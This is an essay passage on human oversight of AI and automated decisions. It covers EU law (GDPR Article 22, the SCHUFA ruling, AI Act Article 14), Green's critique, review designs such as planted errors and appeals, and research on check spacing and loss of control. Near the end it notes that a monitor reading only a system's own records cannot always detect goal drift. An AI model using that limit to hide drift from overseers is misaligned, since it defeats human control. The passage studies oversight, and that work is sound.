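Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander can have full control of a weapon and knowingly use it for an unlawful attack. A person also doesn't have to approve each act. Baum and colleagues propose that the research leader write rules for her agent in advance, including when it must pass a message to her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. She must answer for what it does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This can still fail if her rules are incomplete, if the agent misreads or breaks them, or if she never checks the records.

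### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

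A company could evade a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to press a button. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of drivers it had removed for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

The European Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a ranking like AllotNet's could also count as an automated decision if aid workers relied heavily on it. Nowak is therefore too optimistic in describing a system that only queues people as the arrangement European law provides for.

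Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and watch for automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

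An amendment has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act excludes purely military systems. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a system could meet its design requirements even if its reviewers missed nearly all of its errors.

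### Green's criticism

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require or encourage such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and much of the experimental evidence on human review suggests the same. He also argues that the policies legitimise systems that governments shouldn't use, because an agency can answer complaints by pointing to the official who checks the algorithm.

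Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed the justification and approved. The AI Act goes part of the way. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it, but doesn't require them to win public approval.

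Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on those who know most about the system and gain from using it. It could also protect a bad status quo, because an agency that can't show that its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors may go back to officials working alone, who could make more mistakes. A fairer test would compare the combined system of algorithm and reviewers with what it replaces. Public approval can also become a formality, especially if few people have the time or knowledge to read the evidence.

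### Making a final say real

One common proposal is that reviewers should decide before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested having people either decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask to see it. These interruptions reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's advice, but people liked them less.

Relying less on AI doesn't always improve decisions. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the loan example, a clerk who decides first may correct more of the machine's errors but also overturn more of its right answers.

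*Planted errors* can show which effect is larger. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The inserted pictures may also keep screeners alert, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

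A bank could plant wrong loan decisions in the same way, as long as it removed them before they took effect. It would also need to include decisions known to be correct, to see how many the clerk wrongly overturned. A small test would give only a rough estimate of how many errors she catches. If she caught 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Catching 40 of 100 would narrow the range to about 30 to 50 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, since reviewers in the emissions experiment caught most garbled numbers but few mistakes about the rules.

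Reviewers also need to learn what happened to their corrections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about whether their comments had any effect.

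A *minimum review time* would stop the most blatant rubber-stamping. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 refused claims that a program had flagged. Cigna disputed the account. In laboratory tests by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people given more time followed the AI's answer less closely. But a bored reviewer can do something else until the minimum time has passed, so a limit on cases per day, combined with planted errors to test reviewers, would probably work better.

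Reviewers also need to be able to *refuse a machine's recommendation without penalty*. Polish job centres once used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of their superiors. In the United States, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of an algorithm's prediction. Such a target leaves staff almost no final say. Neither case is a controlled test, but both show why employers should judge reviewers by whether their reversals were right, and never by how few they made.

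*Appeal by the person affected* brings in someone who knows the case and has a strong reason to find any mistake. According to the health research group KFF, patients in America's private Medicare plans appealed only about one in ten refusals of prior approval in 2022, but more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. This suggests that many of the other refusals could have been overturned too, though not necessarily most of them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

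Appeals can also correct single cases without fixing the fault that caused the errors. Australian tribunal members ruled against Robodebt's method from 2017, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor applied them to everyone else, and continued the scheme until 2019. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that people can usually challenge a decision only after someone else has fixed the goals and options. The 616 households in Nowak's demonstration could not even have appealed, because nobody had issued them a refusal.

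### A poster, a refusal and a strike

The table applies the four ways of drawing the line to the festival poster, a refusal of aid and a missile strike on a truck that may be carrying ammunition.

| Line | Poster | Refusal of aid | Strike on the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject, if the list is taste, ethics and lethal force | Person | Person | Person |
| By stakes and reversibility | Machine | Person | Person |
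| By whether anyone can check | Person | Machine for facts, person for priorities | Machine for identifying the truck, person for weighing harm to civilians |
| By direction | No clear answer | Person | Person to fire, machine may block |

The tests disagree most about the poster, where a mistake does the least harm. The director can take the poster down, so the stakes don't require a person to choose it, but nobody can check whether the machine chose well. Asking whether the decision is an approval or a refusal doesn't help, because choosing one draft means refusing thirty-nine others.

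In aid decisions, sorting by checkability and sorting by direction conflict over refusals that are easy to check. A program can reliably spot that a family has applied twice. Sorting by checkability would let it refuse the second application, while sorting by direction would leave that refusal to a person. The agency could let the program refuse duplicates if a family it had confused with another could quickly reach a person. Someone at the agency would still have to decide whether a large family should come before two small ones, because that depends on what the aid is for.

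These ways of drawing the line give the most consistent answers for the strike on the truck. Checkability is the exception, because investigators can often establish what the truck was carrying, but perhaps only after the missile has hit it. Checking then can improve the next strike, but it is too late to help the driver. A machine that may only block firing is no longer the safe choice against an incoming missile, because holding fire can also kill.

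### Will the line move as AI improves?

In their October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues argue that people can automate most checking and space the checks further apart as AI improves, but can't delegate the setting of purposes and standards. They accept much of the objection that any line drawn today will soon be out of date, because machines will make fewer mistakes and people will find new ways to check their work.

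They calculate the spacing from two numbers. Suppose each step of a task is right with a probability of at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were right. A run of *L* steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. If the designers want that probability to be at least *τ* when the next check comes, the longest run they can allow is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

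Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of getting each step right, and the chance that every step between checks is right must be at least *τ*. With *p* at 0.95 and *τ* at 0.5, the AI needs a check every 13 steps. If *p* rises to 0.99, it needs one every 68 steps, and at 0.999 every 692. But if *τ* is 0.9, the 0.99 system needs a check every 10 steps. A better AI raises *p*, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable in order to set *τ*.

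Li and colleagues also show that a system's own records can't always reveal whether it has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records and only one has drifted, a monitor that reads only those records must misjudge one of them. So some information has to come from outside the system, though not necessarily from a person, since a database or a sensor might supply it.

Li and colleagues reach their conclusion about people on a different basis. They consider only systems that serve human purposes under a standard that some person or institution has authorised, and for those systems it is true almost by definition that people must keep the authority to set the standard. This concerns who has authority and doesn't show that people choose purposes more wisely than a machine would. They leave it to society to judge whether the standard is legitimate.

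*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. This distinction is useful for deciding which decisions people should keep. For example, a festival director who stops choosing posters may still decide what they are for.

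She can lose that too. Ji argues that AI now influences which goals look desirable and realistic. If the festival's board asks an AI system what the festival should aim for and adopts the first draft, the board has set the purpose in name only, just as the loan clerk approved the loan in name only.
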